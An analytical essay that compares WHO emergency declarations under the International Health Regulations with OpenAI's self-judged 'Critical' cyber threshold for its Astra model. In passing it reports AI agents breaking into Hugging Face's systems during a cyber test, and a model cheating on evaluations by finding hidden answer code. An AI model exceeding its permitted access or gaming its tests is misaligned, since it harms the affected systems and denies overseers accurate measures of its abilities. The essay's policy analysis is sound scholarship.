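# Emergency declarations of AI capability thresholds, with review afterwards

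## Why might an AI threshold need to be declared in a hurry?

An emergency declaration is a formal finding, by someone with the authority to make it, that a situation has become exceptional. It immediately triggers special measures or advice, before a parliament or an assembly of states could agree on what to do. In the best-known international example, the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, can declare an international health emergency on the advice of an expert committee, and reviewers later examine how the WHO handled it. No international official has a comparable power over artificial intelligence (AI). However, some AI companies publish levels of dangerous ability at which they promise to act, and on 1 September 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, announced that one of its systems had reached the top level of the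 company's scale for cyberattacks.

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies build them in a few countries (the *frontier states*), chiefly the United States and China. A *capability threshold* is a stated level of dangerous ability in an AI system at which extra safeguards, limits or a halt should apply. A health emergency usually starts with sick people, whom doctors can count. But an AI system can cross a capability threshold when nobody has been harmed, and the only sign may be test results inside the company that built it.

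### One threshold, and who judges it

OpenAI sets its thresholds in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which tracks three kinds of ability: helping with biological and chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research itself. Each has two thresholds. A system at the "High" level makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and a system at the "Critical" level opens a new route with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

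OpenAI rates a system Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and build working "zero-day" exploits of every severity, in many well-defended critical systems, without human help. (A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the software's makers, so no fix exists.) The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a general goal. A High system must have adequate safeguards before release, while a Critical one must have them during development. OpenAI has committed to halt further development of a Critical system until it has specified safeguards and security standards fit for that level. The halt therefore ends once OpenAI has specified them, and no outsider has to agree that they are good enough.

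OpenAI also decides whether a system has crossed the line. Automated tests come first, and their results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The group weighs the results with any other evidence it has, can ask for deeper study, and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision, appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group. A committee of the board of directors can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. The framework has a fast track for a risk that develops suddenly.

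Governments have only a limited role in OpenAI's decisions about thresholds. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. When OpenAI assesses which abilities create a risk of severe harm, it uses feedback "where appropriate" from the US government, the European Commission and "other government agencies", as well as academics and industry bodies. Some governments can therefore help identify the dangers, at OpenAI's discretion, but the framework gives them no vote on whether a particular system has crossed a threshold.

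### Astra, from doubt to release

In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply its top threshold to Astra, a model still in development. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had come to this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal results and on the advice of experts. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High, and had released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity only that February.

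OpenAI continued some work on Astra but paused internal uses that did not meet stricter security rules. It also set up monitoring of the model's reasoning and actions, and committed to testing the model with government agencies and with safety organisations that it would select. It had reason to be careful, because in July OpenAI agents taking a cyber test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra played no part in the break-in, but OpenAI afterwards paused some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks, and kept a large training run on hold until 28 August.

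On 18 August, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical levels. The company had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached those levels.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) followed on 1 September and announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical cyber threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working exploits. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days it had discovered during the test. In expert-led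 trials, it broke out of a well-defended browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a well-defended operating system.

The same post contained a second judgement, that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI would withhold the model's strongest cyber functions from general users, and OpenAI named a small group of testers as the first to get them. GPT-6 Astra launched on 3 September, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The finding came 25 days after the doubt and two days before the launch.

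OpenAI did more here than it had to. It told the public of its doubt within a day and delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened protections. But OpenAI had defined the level itself, and it also judged its own model against the definition and chose the response, including how much of the promised halt the circumstances called for. It has since done so again. On 5 November it released a model built to find and exploit security flaws, which it had also rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers (CNA, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*). Twelve days later it launched Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). The first Astra had been on the market for less than eleven weeks.

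### How fast the abilities grow

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, produces the best-known measure of how fast AI capabilities are growing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defined the "50% time horizon" as the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long skilled people take to do it. METR first estimated that this time horizon doubled every seven months, or a little over threefold a year. By early 2026 the post *METR Time Horizons* put the growth at about tenfold a year. METR's newest figures are in its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on a report in The Information, says the time horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months, again about tenfold a year, and that the best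 models finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

Scores on a single test can rise faster still. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments that a system must learn to handle as it goes. *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the test, reports that no frontier model scored as much as 1% when the test was released in March 2026. Six months later GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, but with supporting software that rival developers cannot use. Live Science reports that the same model scored 62.7% on the test's neutral set-up, which is still a very steep rise in six months.

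There is also some evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Readers can check little of this estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

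These numbers need some discounting. The time horizon depends on what counts as success. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended on how the testers treated the model's frequent cheating, such as digging out hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The tasks also favour work that a computer can mark. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement, and the models did poorly on them. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that METR staff found none of the evaluations designed by the models useful.

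Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI does in real work and that the gap is widening. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) supports at least the first claim. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, and 35% of its four-to-eight-hour tasks. That is far short of a 50% success rate on tasks that take a working week. But the same figures were 23% and 13% in March, so agents are improving at real work.

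Naam's objection is strongest against claims that AI will soon run its own research, which takes judgement about what to try next. It is weaker against the Critical cyber level, because a machine can check whether an exploit works, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) has brought its largest gains in domains where results can be checked this way, especially coding. A sudden jump therefore seems most likely in cyber ability, and Astra's results look like one.

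### Too slow or too narrow

Many states could settle such a matter by negotiation, but they would have to agree on what to measure, who measures it and what follows from the result, and their governments would have to approve the text. That takes months at least, and usually years for a treaty. If METR's trend held, a one-year negotiation would start when the best systems could manage a week's work and end when they could manage about ten weeks' work. Even at half that pace, the systems would be more capable at the end of the negotiation than at the start. Astra went from "cannot rule out" to the market in 27 days, less time than even a quick negotiation would take.

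Any workable scheme would need general rules negotiated beforehand, which avoids some of this. Someone would still have to decide at the time whether a particular system has crossed the threshold.

A single company can make that decision overnight, as OpenAI did, and a single government could perhaps do it in a week. But this leaves out *non-developing states*, where nobody builds frontier AI, whether they are rich like Norway or poor like Malawi. These states share the risk. CNA reported that during its work on GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI used the model to help build working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Linux runs on servers in every country. OpenAI sent critical findings and proposed repairs to the maintainers, which helps a hospital in Lilongwe as much as one in California. If the company had misjudged its safeguards, the hospital in Lilongwe would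 have been just as exposed, though Malawi's government had no part in the judgement.

Companies are partly responsible for the hurry. A virus spreads by itself, whereas a model reaches the public when its developer releases it, and OpenAI could have held Astra back for six months while others examined it. Holding a model back does not remove all the urgency, though. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, before any of the agents' work was released to customers, so a dangerous system can do damage while its developer is still deciding whether to release it. Competitors may also not wait. If another developer releases a comparable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its own, provided that it acknowledges the change publicly, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more protective than the other developer. A finding that bound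 all developers at once would remove much of the reason for that clause, but only if it came quickly.

A *determination* is a formal finding by an authorised person or body that an emergency exists or that a system has crossed a threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the Anthropic assessment alongside the company's own safety policy and concluded that one of the company's thresholds, for "dramatic acceleration" of research, looked already crossed (quoted by thezvi). She may be right, but she has no authority to make a determination, so her conclusion doesn't bring any safeguard into force.

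Determinations made quickly will sometimes be bad, so the power to make them usually comes with some form of review. A *confirming review* is a check soon after the determination, by a body that can uphold it, change it or end it. The power of OpenAI's board to reverse the chief executive is a private version of this. A *lessons review* is a later inquiry into how the people in charge handled the emergency, and it cannot undo the determination. OpenAI did something similar on a small scale when it tested afterwards whether its production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. A state hurt by a bad determination can still get relief from a confirming review, while a lessons review can offer it only an explanation and perhaps better conduct next time. Neither review helps much when nobody makes a determination, unless outsiders can request one.

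Can one official or a small body declare that an AI threshold has been crossed, then account for the decision afterwards to all states, including those that build no frontier AI?

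## How does the WHO declare an international emergency?

The Director-General's power to declare an emergency comes from the International Health Regulations (IHR). The World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of the WHO's member states, rewrote the IHR in 2005 after the SARS outbreak. They have been in force since 2007 and have 197 parties. They bind every member state that does not reject them by a deadline, so they avoid the slow round of ratifications that a treaty needs.

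An international health emergency is legally called a "public health emergency of international concern", or PHEIC. In June 2024, the World Health Assembly changed the rules for determining whether an event is a PHEIC. WHO sent governments the new text in its *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), and it took effect for most of them on 19 September 2025. Eleven states, including the United States, rejected it.

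### How the WHO hears of an outbreak

The procedure starts with national health officials. Under Annex 1, each state must be able to assess reports of urgent events within 48 hours. Under Article 6, it must notify the WHO within 24 hours of an assessment that finds a possible PHEIC. The two limits add up to three days, but neither period begins until someone reports an event, and a rural clinic may take weeks to suspect that anything is unusual.

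Officials use a flow chart in Annex 2 to decide whether to notify. A case of smallpox, SARS, polio from a wild virus or a new subtype of human influenza goes straight to the WHO. For other events of potential international concern, officials ask four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread across borders?
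- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

A state must notify the WHO if its officials answer "yes" to at least two of the questions. Otherwise, they reassess when they know more. They must always go through the questions for certain diseases, such as cholera, yellow fever and Ebola, and for events of unknown cause. The 2024 amendments specifically mention clusters of severe respiratory illness with an unknown or new cause, which is how COVID-19 was first noticed.

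The bar for notifying the WHO is low, which is sensible because the state only has to find that the event *may* be an emergency. One of the examples Annex 2 gives to guide the answers is an event that poses a significant risk even though few or no people have fallen ill. The IHR therefore cover risks as well as harm that has already occurred, which matters for any comparison with AI. The weakness is that the state answers the questions about its own territory, and it will lose trade and tourists if the answers are "yes".

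Under Article 9, the WHO may use reports from other sources, such as a newspaper, a doctor or another government, without waiting for an official notification. Before acting on such a report, it must try to verify it with the state concerned, which has 24 hours under Article 10 to reply and share any public health information it has. States must also, as far as practicable, tell the WHO within 24 hours when they find evidence, such as an imported case, of a risk abroad.

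If a state refuses the WHO's offer to assess the event together, the WHO can tell other states what it knows. The amendments made this somewhat more likely by changing "may" to "should" in the provision on sharing the information when the size of the risk justifies it (European Commission, *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2024). The WHO must still take the reluctant state's views into account, and it has no right to send inspectors uninvited.

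Article 11 protects governments that report. The WHO generally does not share what a state has told it with other states until certain conditions hold, such as international spread of the disease, likely failure of containment, or the determination of a PHEIC. A determination therefore releases information as well as raising an alarm. States far from the outbreak benefit most because they have no other way to see the evidence.

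### What counts as an emergency

Article 1 of the International Health Regulations defines an international emergency as an extraordinary event that creates a health risk for other states because disease could spread across borders, and that may need a coordinated international response. The definition sets no minimum number of cases or deaths, and the regulations do not define "extraordinary".

OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity at least describes a task that a system can or cannot do. The definition of a PHEIC has nothing so testable in it, so much more depends on the judgement of the person who applies it. Article 12 contains five things that the Director-General must consider:

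- information from the affected states, meaning those in which the event is occurring;
- the Annex 2 flow chart;
- the advice of the Emergency Committee, a group of experts whom the Director-General convenes for the event;
- scientific principles and the available evidence;
- an assessment of the risks to human health, of international spread and of disruption to international traffic.

None of the five factors in Article 12 outranks the others, and the last part of the list can support either declaring or waiting. A Director-General who expects governments to close their borders in panic might declare early to advise against closures, or might hold back for fear that the declaration would cause the panic. Article 12 does not settle which is right.

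Member states have some influence over the method. In the resolution that adopted the changes, *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)*, the World Health Assembly asked the Director-General to develop an approach to assessing risk for these decisions and to review it regularly with member states. They can therefore argue about the general approach beforehand, but they do not vote on particular outbreaks.

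### The two routes in Article 12

A Director-General who thinks a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) is occurring must consult the affected states before declaring one. Before 2024 the duty covered the state where the event "arises"; now it covers every state where the event "is occurring". This makes little difference for an outbreak in one or two countries, but if a disease has reached thirty, the Director-General must consult thirty governments, any of which might object.

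If the Director-General and the affected states agree that an event is a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), the Director-General may declare one immediately. The Emergency Committee then advises on *temporary recommendations*, the time-limited, non-binding advice to states that accompanies a PHEIC. If the Director-General and the states have not agreed within 48 hours, the Director-General must follow the committee procedure in Article 49. The committee hears from the affected states and advises on whether the event is a PHEIC, and the Director-General decides.

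An objecting state can therefore cause a delay, but it cannot veto a determination.

Before May 2026, no Director-General had declared a PHEIC without first convening a committee. On 15 May, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda confirmed outbreaks of Ebola disease caused by the Bundibugyo virus. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, consulted both countries' health ministers before declaring a PHEIC on 17 May in WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Three days later, he told reporters that this was a first and gave the need for urgent action as a reason (WHO, 2026). He convened the committee on 19 May, according to a WHO statement reprinted by allAfrica, and WHO issued temporary recommendations on 22 May in *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee regarding the epidemic of Ebola* (2026).

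The declaration came two days after the laboratory results, and the formal recommendations followed five days later. In the meantime, the statement of 17 May already gave states some advice.

Article 12 is a little unclear about whether the Director-General can declare an emergency before the committee has given advice. It lists that advice among the five things the Director-General "shall consider" in making a determination. This probably means the Director-General must consider the advice only if there is some, because when the Director-General and the affected country agree that there is an emergency, Article 12 sends only the question of recommendations to the committee. Still, a Director-General who acts first has no committee to share the blame if the declaration turns out badly.

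The time limits in the whole procedure look like this:

| Step | Time limit | Source in the IHR |
|---|---|---|
| National officials assess a report of an urgent event | 48 hours | Annex 1 |
| The state notifies the WHO after its assessment | 24 hours | Article 6 |
| The state answers a WHO request to verify a report | 24 hours | Article 10 |
| The Director-General and the affected states try to agree | 48 hours | Article 12 |
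| The Director-General convenes the committee | None | Article 49 |
| The committee gives its views | None | Article 49 |
| The Director-General decides | None | Articles 12 and 49 |

If every state met its deadlines, a disputed case would reach the committee about five days after the first report arrived at the national level, and an agreed case could be settled within three days. Both are much shorter than the 25 days OpenAI took to settle its doubt about Astra.

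But these deadlines apply to states and barely constrain the WHO. After the 48 hours of consultation, the Director-General has no deadline for convening the committee or for making the decision that follows. Berman and Sharma (2024), in *The New Amendments to the International Health Regulations*, reviewed the criticisms that followed COVID-19 and judged the alert system too slow for a fast-moving respiratory virus. The 2024 amendments did not add a deadline for the WHO. They affect speed only indirectly, through earlier consultation and a slightly firmer expectation that the WHO will share what it knows.

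### The committee and the affected state

The Director-General picks the members of the Emergency Committee, mostly from a standing roster of experts. Under Article 47 the Director-General also appoints the roster, but every state can ask for one expert of its choice to be included. This does not guarantee that expert a place on any committee.

Under Article 48, the Director-General must choose committee members with the expertise a particular event requires, and must consider fair geographical representation. The committee should include at least one expert nominated by an affected state. The Director-General can also appoint technical advisers, and decides how long members serve so that the same people can follow an event to its end.

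The committee elects its own chair and writes a short report after each meeting. In most other respects it depends on the Director-General, who sets the agenda, supplies the information and may propose draft recommendations. It gives its views only when the Director-General asks for them, so its members cannot call a meeting themselves, even if they are worried. Meetings can take place by video call or email, which removes one common cause of delay.

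Affected states can present their case to the committee, and the Director-General must send them the date and agenda with as much notice as circumstances allow. They cannot ask for a postponement to prepare. Article 49 does not give other states the right to present a case, even neighbours that expect the disease within a week. A neighbour can send the WHO evidence but cannot formally demand a determination.

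The Director-General alone makes the final decision, and can declare an emergency or decline to declare one against the committee's unanimous advice. Article 49 requires the WHO to send all states the determination, the evidence supporting any recommendations, and the committee members' names and views, and then to make this information public, so everyone can see if the Director-General has overruled the committee.

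The IHR contain no real confirming review. If the WHO and a state disagree over the interpretation or application of the regulations, the dispute goes to the World Health Assembly under Article 56. The Assembly normally meets once a year, and the article does not suspend the emergency in the meantime. Affected states may also propose that the Director-General end a PHEIC or its recommendations, and may argue for this before the committee. This can bring relief much sooner than the Assembly could, but the request goes to the same official who made the determination.

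### What follows from a determination

Once a PHEIC exists, the Director-General must issue temporary recommendations. Under Article 18, these can advise anything from no special measures to medical checks, vaccination, quarantine or refusing entry to people from affected areas. Under Article 17, the measures should not burden trade or intrude on people more than a reasonably available alternative that would protect health equally well.

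Article 1 defines the recommendations as non-binding advice. A state breaks no rule merely by ignoring them, and the WHO cannot fine it, close its airports or send in staff against its will. Declaring an emergency doesn't release a fixed sum of money. The WHO must try to help states obtain medicines, vaccines and other health products, but other governments have to assist only as far as their own laws and available resources allow.

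The recommendations still have some legal weight because of Article 43, which covers states that want to go further. Such a state must base its measures on scientific principles and the available evidence. If it turns away travellers or goods, or delays them for more than 24 hours, it must inform the WHO within 48 hours and give its health reasons, unless a recommendation already covers the measure. The WHO can ask the state to reconsider, and the state must review the measure within three months. A government that follows the recommendations avoids most of this explaining. This puts mild pressure on governments to follow them, but not enough to stop one that is determined to close its border.

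Temporary recommendations have a *lapse date*, a date on which they end unless renewed. Article 15 sets it at three months after the Director-General issues them. The Director-General can extend them for up to three months at a time, but not beyond the second World Health Assembly after the emergency is declared. The Assembly meets yearly, so this limit falls between about one and two years later, depending on the month in which the emergency began. The three-month rule forces a review. For example, the Ebola committee held its second meeting on 18 August 2026 (WHO, *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee on the epidemic of Ebola*, 2026), four days before the May recommendations were due to expire.

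The PHEIC itself has no expiry date and lasts until the Director-General decides it is over. Before ending it, Article 12 requires the Director-General to consult the affected states and then follow the committee procedure in Article 49, even if everyone already agrees. By contrast, the Director-General can start an emergency without waiting for the committee. The 2024 amendments spelled out that the ground for ending a PHEIC is that the event no longer meets the definition. For a risk that persists after an emergency, the WHO can issue "standing" recommendations, which are equally non-binding. These go through a different expert group, the Review Committee, and then to the next Assembly for consideration.

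It makes some sense to require regular renewal for advice to restrict travel but not for the finding that an emergency exists, because the advice can cost a country a great deal and the finding costs less to leave in place. But this assumes that governments react to the advice and not to the label. If an exporter's customers cancel orders when they hear the word "emergency", the exporter gets no relief when a recommendation lapses.

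### An alarm with no lower setting

Until 2025, the Director-General could only declare an emergency or decline to declare one. The international law scholar José Alvarez was among those who objected to this all-or-nothing system, in *The WHO in the Age of the Coronavirus*. A Director-General who was worried but unsure had to choose between saying there was no emergency, which sounded reassuring, and declaring one that might prove unnecessary.

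Critics therefore proposed a scale. In the version Berman and Sharma describe, level 1 would mean a high-risk outbreak in one country that could spread, level 2 limited spread in several countries, and level 3 large clusters in several countries with local person-to-person spread. A scale like this would give governments time to prepare. However, the upper two levels depend on spread that has already happened, so the alarm would tend to lag behind a fast virus.

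The 2024 amendments added a level above the PHEIC, called a "pandemic emergency". This is a PHEIC that is caused by a communicable disease and meets four further conditions. The disease must have spread widely to and within several states, be overwhelming their health systems, and be causing substantial social or economic disruption. For each of these three conditions, a high risk of it happening is enough. The fourth is that the event needs rapid, fair and stronger international action that involves whole governments and societies.

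The procedure for this top level is the same as for an ordinary PHEIC. After determining a PHEIC, the Director-General must decide whether it is also a pandemic emergency, and the committee may advise on both. Tedros made both decisions on 17 May 2026, finding that the Ebola epidemic was a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency.

It is less clear what the new "pandemic emergency" label changes. Habibi, Eccleston-Turner and Burci (2025), in *The 2024 Amendments to the International Health Regulations*, explain it as a response to worries that the WHO had no authority to declare a "pandemic". They expected it might have substantial legal consequences under a future pandemic agreement, but called this largely uncertain. The Pandemic Agreement that states negotiated alongside the amendments copies the definition and has no declaration process of its own, so the Director-General's decision under the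 IHR would also trigger duties under the agreement for its parties. Under the IHR alone, a pandemic emergency leads to the same non-binding temporary recommendations as any other PHEIC.

The amendments therefore do little for a Director-General who is worried but unsure. An earlier draft would have helped more, because it allowed the Director-General to issue an "early action alert" with information and advice about an event that did not amount to a PHEIC. Negotiators dropped the alert. Berman and Sharma think it would have increased transparency, and that governments hesitate over such duties to share information partly because they fear damaged reputations and early trade restrictions.

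That fear is reasonable, because a country that loses its tourists over a level 1 alert suffers much the same harm as it would under a full PHEIC, for an outbreak that may come to nothing. People may also understand an alarm more readily if it is rare. But when the only warning is at the top of the scale, the Director-General is under heavy pressure to get one decision right and has good reason to wait for another week of data. The WHO can still publish information and give advice without a PHEIC, so the system is not entirely all-or-nothing. However, it has no formal step that obliges the Director-General to say that something is wrong before the outbreak is bad enough to declare a PHEIC.

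## How fast and how sound have WHO declarations been?

A declaration can come too late, misjudge the danger, or lead governments to do too little. Since the regulations took effect in 2007, Directors-General have convened twelve Emergency Committees and declared nine emergencies, according to Tribune Online's *WHO demands faster vaccine trials as DR Congo death toll hits 5,900* (2026). Most of the nine came late. Clear false alarms are harder to find, and the hardest thing to judge is how much good any of the declarations did.

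### Nine declarations

In this table, "first alert" means the earliest report to the WHO of the event that later became an emergency. Most of the history for events up to January 2020 comes from *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees* (Mullen, Potter and colleagues, 2020).

| Emergency | First alert to WHO | Determination | Days between | Committee's advice | Outcome |
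|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | Mid-April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | About 14 | In favour at first meeting | Ended August 2010 |
| Polio | No single alert | 5 May 2014 | – | In favour at first meeting | Still in force ten years later |
| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 | In favour at first meeting | Over 28,600 cases and 11,000 deaths; ended March 2016 |
| Zika and neurological disorders | December 2015 | 1 February 2016 | About 60 | In favour at first meeting | Ended November 2016 |
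| Ebola, DR Congo | 1 August 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 350 | Against at three meetings, in favour at the fourth | 3,481 cases and 2,299 deaths; ended June 2020 |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 | Divided at first meeting, in favour at the second | Pandemic; ended May 2023 |
| Mpox | 7 May 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 77 | Against at first meeting, no agreement at the second | Ended May 2023 |
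| Mpox, second emergency | No single alert | 14 August 2024 | – | In favour at first meeting | Ended September 2025 |
| Ebola Bundibugyo | 5 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 12 | None beforehand; in favour two days later | Over 12,000 cases and 5,900 deaths by 24 November 2026 |

Neither polio nor the second mpox emergency has a natural starting date, because polio had been spreading for decades and the mpox epidemic had been building in central Africa for more than a year. For Zika, the count starts when the WHO and its regional office for the Americas issued an alert about neurological disorders, because the committee treated those disorders, and not the virus alone, as the emergency. Counting from Zika's arrival in Brazil would give a longer wait.

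In the seven cases with a usable date, the wait ranged from 12 to 350 days, with a median of about two months. Under the time limits in the regulations, a disputed case could reach the committee in about five days. Only the 2009 and 2026 declarations came faster than the 25 days OpenAI took to settle its doubt about Astra.

Much of this time passed before any committee met. In West Africa, 136 of the 138 days had passed when the Director-General convened the first meeting, and the committee then took two days to advise a declaration. International commissions later strongly criticised the WHO for the wait. The WHO first heard of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a disease caused by a new coronavirus, in September 2012, but a committee did not discuss it until about ten months later. Committees can meet quickly, as in 2009, when the first one met by teleconference within 48 hours of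 the decision to convene it, according to the WHO's account in *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*. The lack of a deadline for convening a committee has probably caused more delay than the committees' own deliberations, with the 2018 Ebola outbreak as the main exception.

### Ebola in DR Congo, 2018–19

The Congolese government declared an outbreak of Ebola in the east of the country on 1 August 2018. The Emergency Committee met in October 2018 and in April and June 2019, and each time it advised against declaring an international emergency. Tedros could have overruled the committee but followed its advice.

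The June decision is the hardest to defend. Global Times' *DR Congo Ebola outbreak not considered health emergency of int'l concern* reported that Uganda had confirmed its first cases that week, and that a five-year-old boy and his grandmother had died there. The committee accepted that the outbreak was extraordinary and had spread internationally, which are two of the three criteria for a PHEIC. It also called on the international community to "step up funding and support", but concluded that the outbreak did not meet all three criteria. The missing one was presumably the possible need for a coordinated international response, which the committee did not accept until its fourth meeting. Mullen and colleagues cite this as an example of inconsistent interpretation, because the committee had already said that the government, the WHO and their partners must intensify the response.

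The most likely explanation is that the members doubted a declaration would help. They had debated its possible unintended consequences, and in one statement they gave as a reason that formal recommendations would not improve the response. The concern was sensible, since frightened neighbouring countries might have closed borders that health workers and supplies had to cross. But whether a declaration would help is a separate question from whether an emergency exists.

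The committee's advice changed on 17 July 2019, after a first case in Goma, a Congolese city of two million people on the Rwandan border, and Tedros accepted it the same day. The committee had earlier treated the expected effects of a declaration as a reason to wait. It now also treated them as a reason to act, hoping that a declaration would make the world "take notice". Hemmat and colleagues (2025), in *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?*, point out that a need for attention is not among the criteria either.

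It is unclear whether the delay led to more deaths, or how many. At the Council on Foreign Relations meeting *Trade, Traffic, and the Future of the International Health Regulations*, held the day after the declaration, the host noted that the WHO had generally won praise for its response to the outbreak, so a serious effort was already under way before then. But the committee had complained in June that a lack of money and staff was holding back the response, and an earlier declaration might have helped with both. The outbreak lasted almost a year after the declaration.

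### COVID-19, January 2020

The COVID-19 committee had 15 members, one of whom soon described its work in *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* (Jee, 2020). It first met on 22 January 2020, three weeks after the WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, China. The members thought they had too little information and asked the Chinese authorities for more (Villarreal, 2022). The next day they split almost equally and advised that it was too early to declare an emergency. They met again on 30 January and recommended a declaration, which Tedros made that day.

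By then mainland China had confirmed 7,736 cases and 179 deaths, and 21 other countries had confirmed 107 cases in total, according to a comment in a Lancet journal that Medical Brief summarised. The committee said it changed its advice because the number of cases abroad was growing. But it had accepted a week earlier that the virus was passing from person to person, and under the definition a *risk* of international spread is enough. By waiting for more cases abroad, the committee set a higher bar than the regulations do.

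Some observers objected at the time. Stephen Griffin of the University of Leeds said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to WHO decision* that he was surprised, because the virus seemed to spread about as easily as SARS and had already passed through four generations of infection. *The Declaration of a Public Health Emergency of International Concern* (2020), a post on the legal blog Opinio Juris, argued more broadly that the WHO and its agents had not properly interpreted and applied the rules that member states had written.

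In the committee's defence, it had little data, most of it from one government. In their statement of 23 January, its members also criticised the "restrictive and binary nature" of the decision. They might well have used an intermediate level that day if one had existed. The lack of one doesn't fully excuse the delay, because half of them were ready to declare an emergency on the same data.

This delay was short compared with the others in the table, but a week's delay does far more harm with a virus that spreads through the air and has just reached a new population than with polio. Tedros could also have acted on 23 January without defying his experts, because they had no clear majority. He therefore bears more responsibility for that week than if the committee had been united.

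### Mpox, 2022

In May 2022 mpox, a viral disease that causes fever and a painful rash, began to spread in countries that had never had an outbreak of it. The committee met in June and noted the spread, but few patients were seriously ill or in hospital. Its members disagreed but eventually advised that the outbreak was not a PHEIC.

The committee met again in July and still did not agree. According to press reports at the time, nine members opposed a declaration and six favoured it. Tedros declared an emergency anyway on 23 July. Hemmat and colleagues describe this as the first time a Director-General had overruled a committee on whether to declare.

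The Director-General had a good case on the wording of the definition. The disease had already crossed many borders, and countries needed to coordinate vaccines, testing and advice. An outbreak in dozens of places where the disease was new was at least unusual. His opponents' best point was severity. "Extraordinary" could easily be read to include how badly people are suffering. If it doesn't, a Director-General could declare an emergency over an infection that is new and widespread but mild. The regulations don't settle this, so both sides could claim to be applying them.

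The later course of the 2022 mpox outbreak does not settle the question either. Cases fell, and Tedros ended the emergency in May 2023, which is consistent with the declaration having worked and with the outbreak fading without it. In 2024 the committee supported a second mpox emergency, a day after Africa's health agency had declared one for the continent. Its members were still unanimous in February 2025 that this emergency should continue, according to a WHO report reposted on a blog (etidiohnew, 2025, *3rd meeting of IHR(2005) Emergency Committee regarding the upsurge of mpox 2024*). Experts who had doubts in 2022 were therefore not opposed to mpox emergencies in principle.

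The 2022 decision is also the best example of how the Director-General's accountability should work. The published reports contained the members' arguments on each criterion, for and against, and Tedros gave his own reasons. Critics knew who had made the decision and could see what the experts had advised.

### Ebola Bundibugyo, May 2026

On 5 May 2026 the WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in Mongbwalu, a mining area in the north-east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where four health workers had died within four days. The provincial laboratory tested 20 samples from a neighbouring district with the standard Ebola test, which cannot detect the Bundibugyo virus, and all were negative. The national laboratory in Kinshasa found the virus on 15 May. WHO (2026) described a "critical four-week detection gap" between the start of the first known patient's symptoms and confirmation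 of the virus, as did the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), according to Health Policy Watch's *DRC Ebola outbreak may be much larger than currently reported*. However, the WHO's dates, late April to 15 May, are about three weeks apart.

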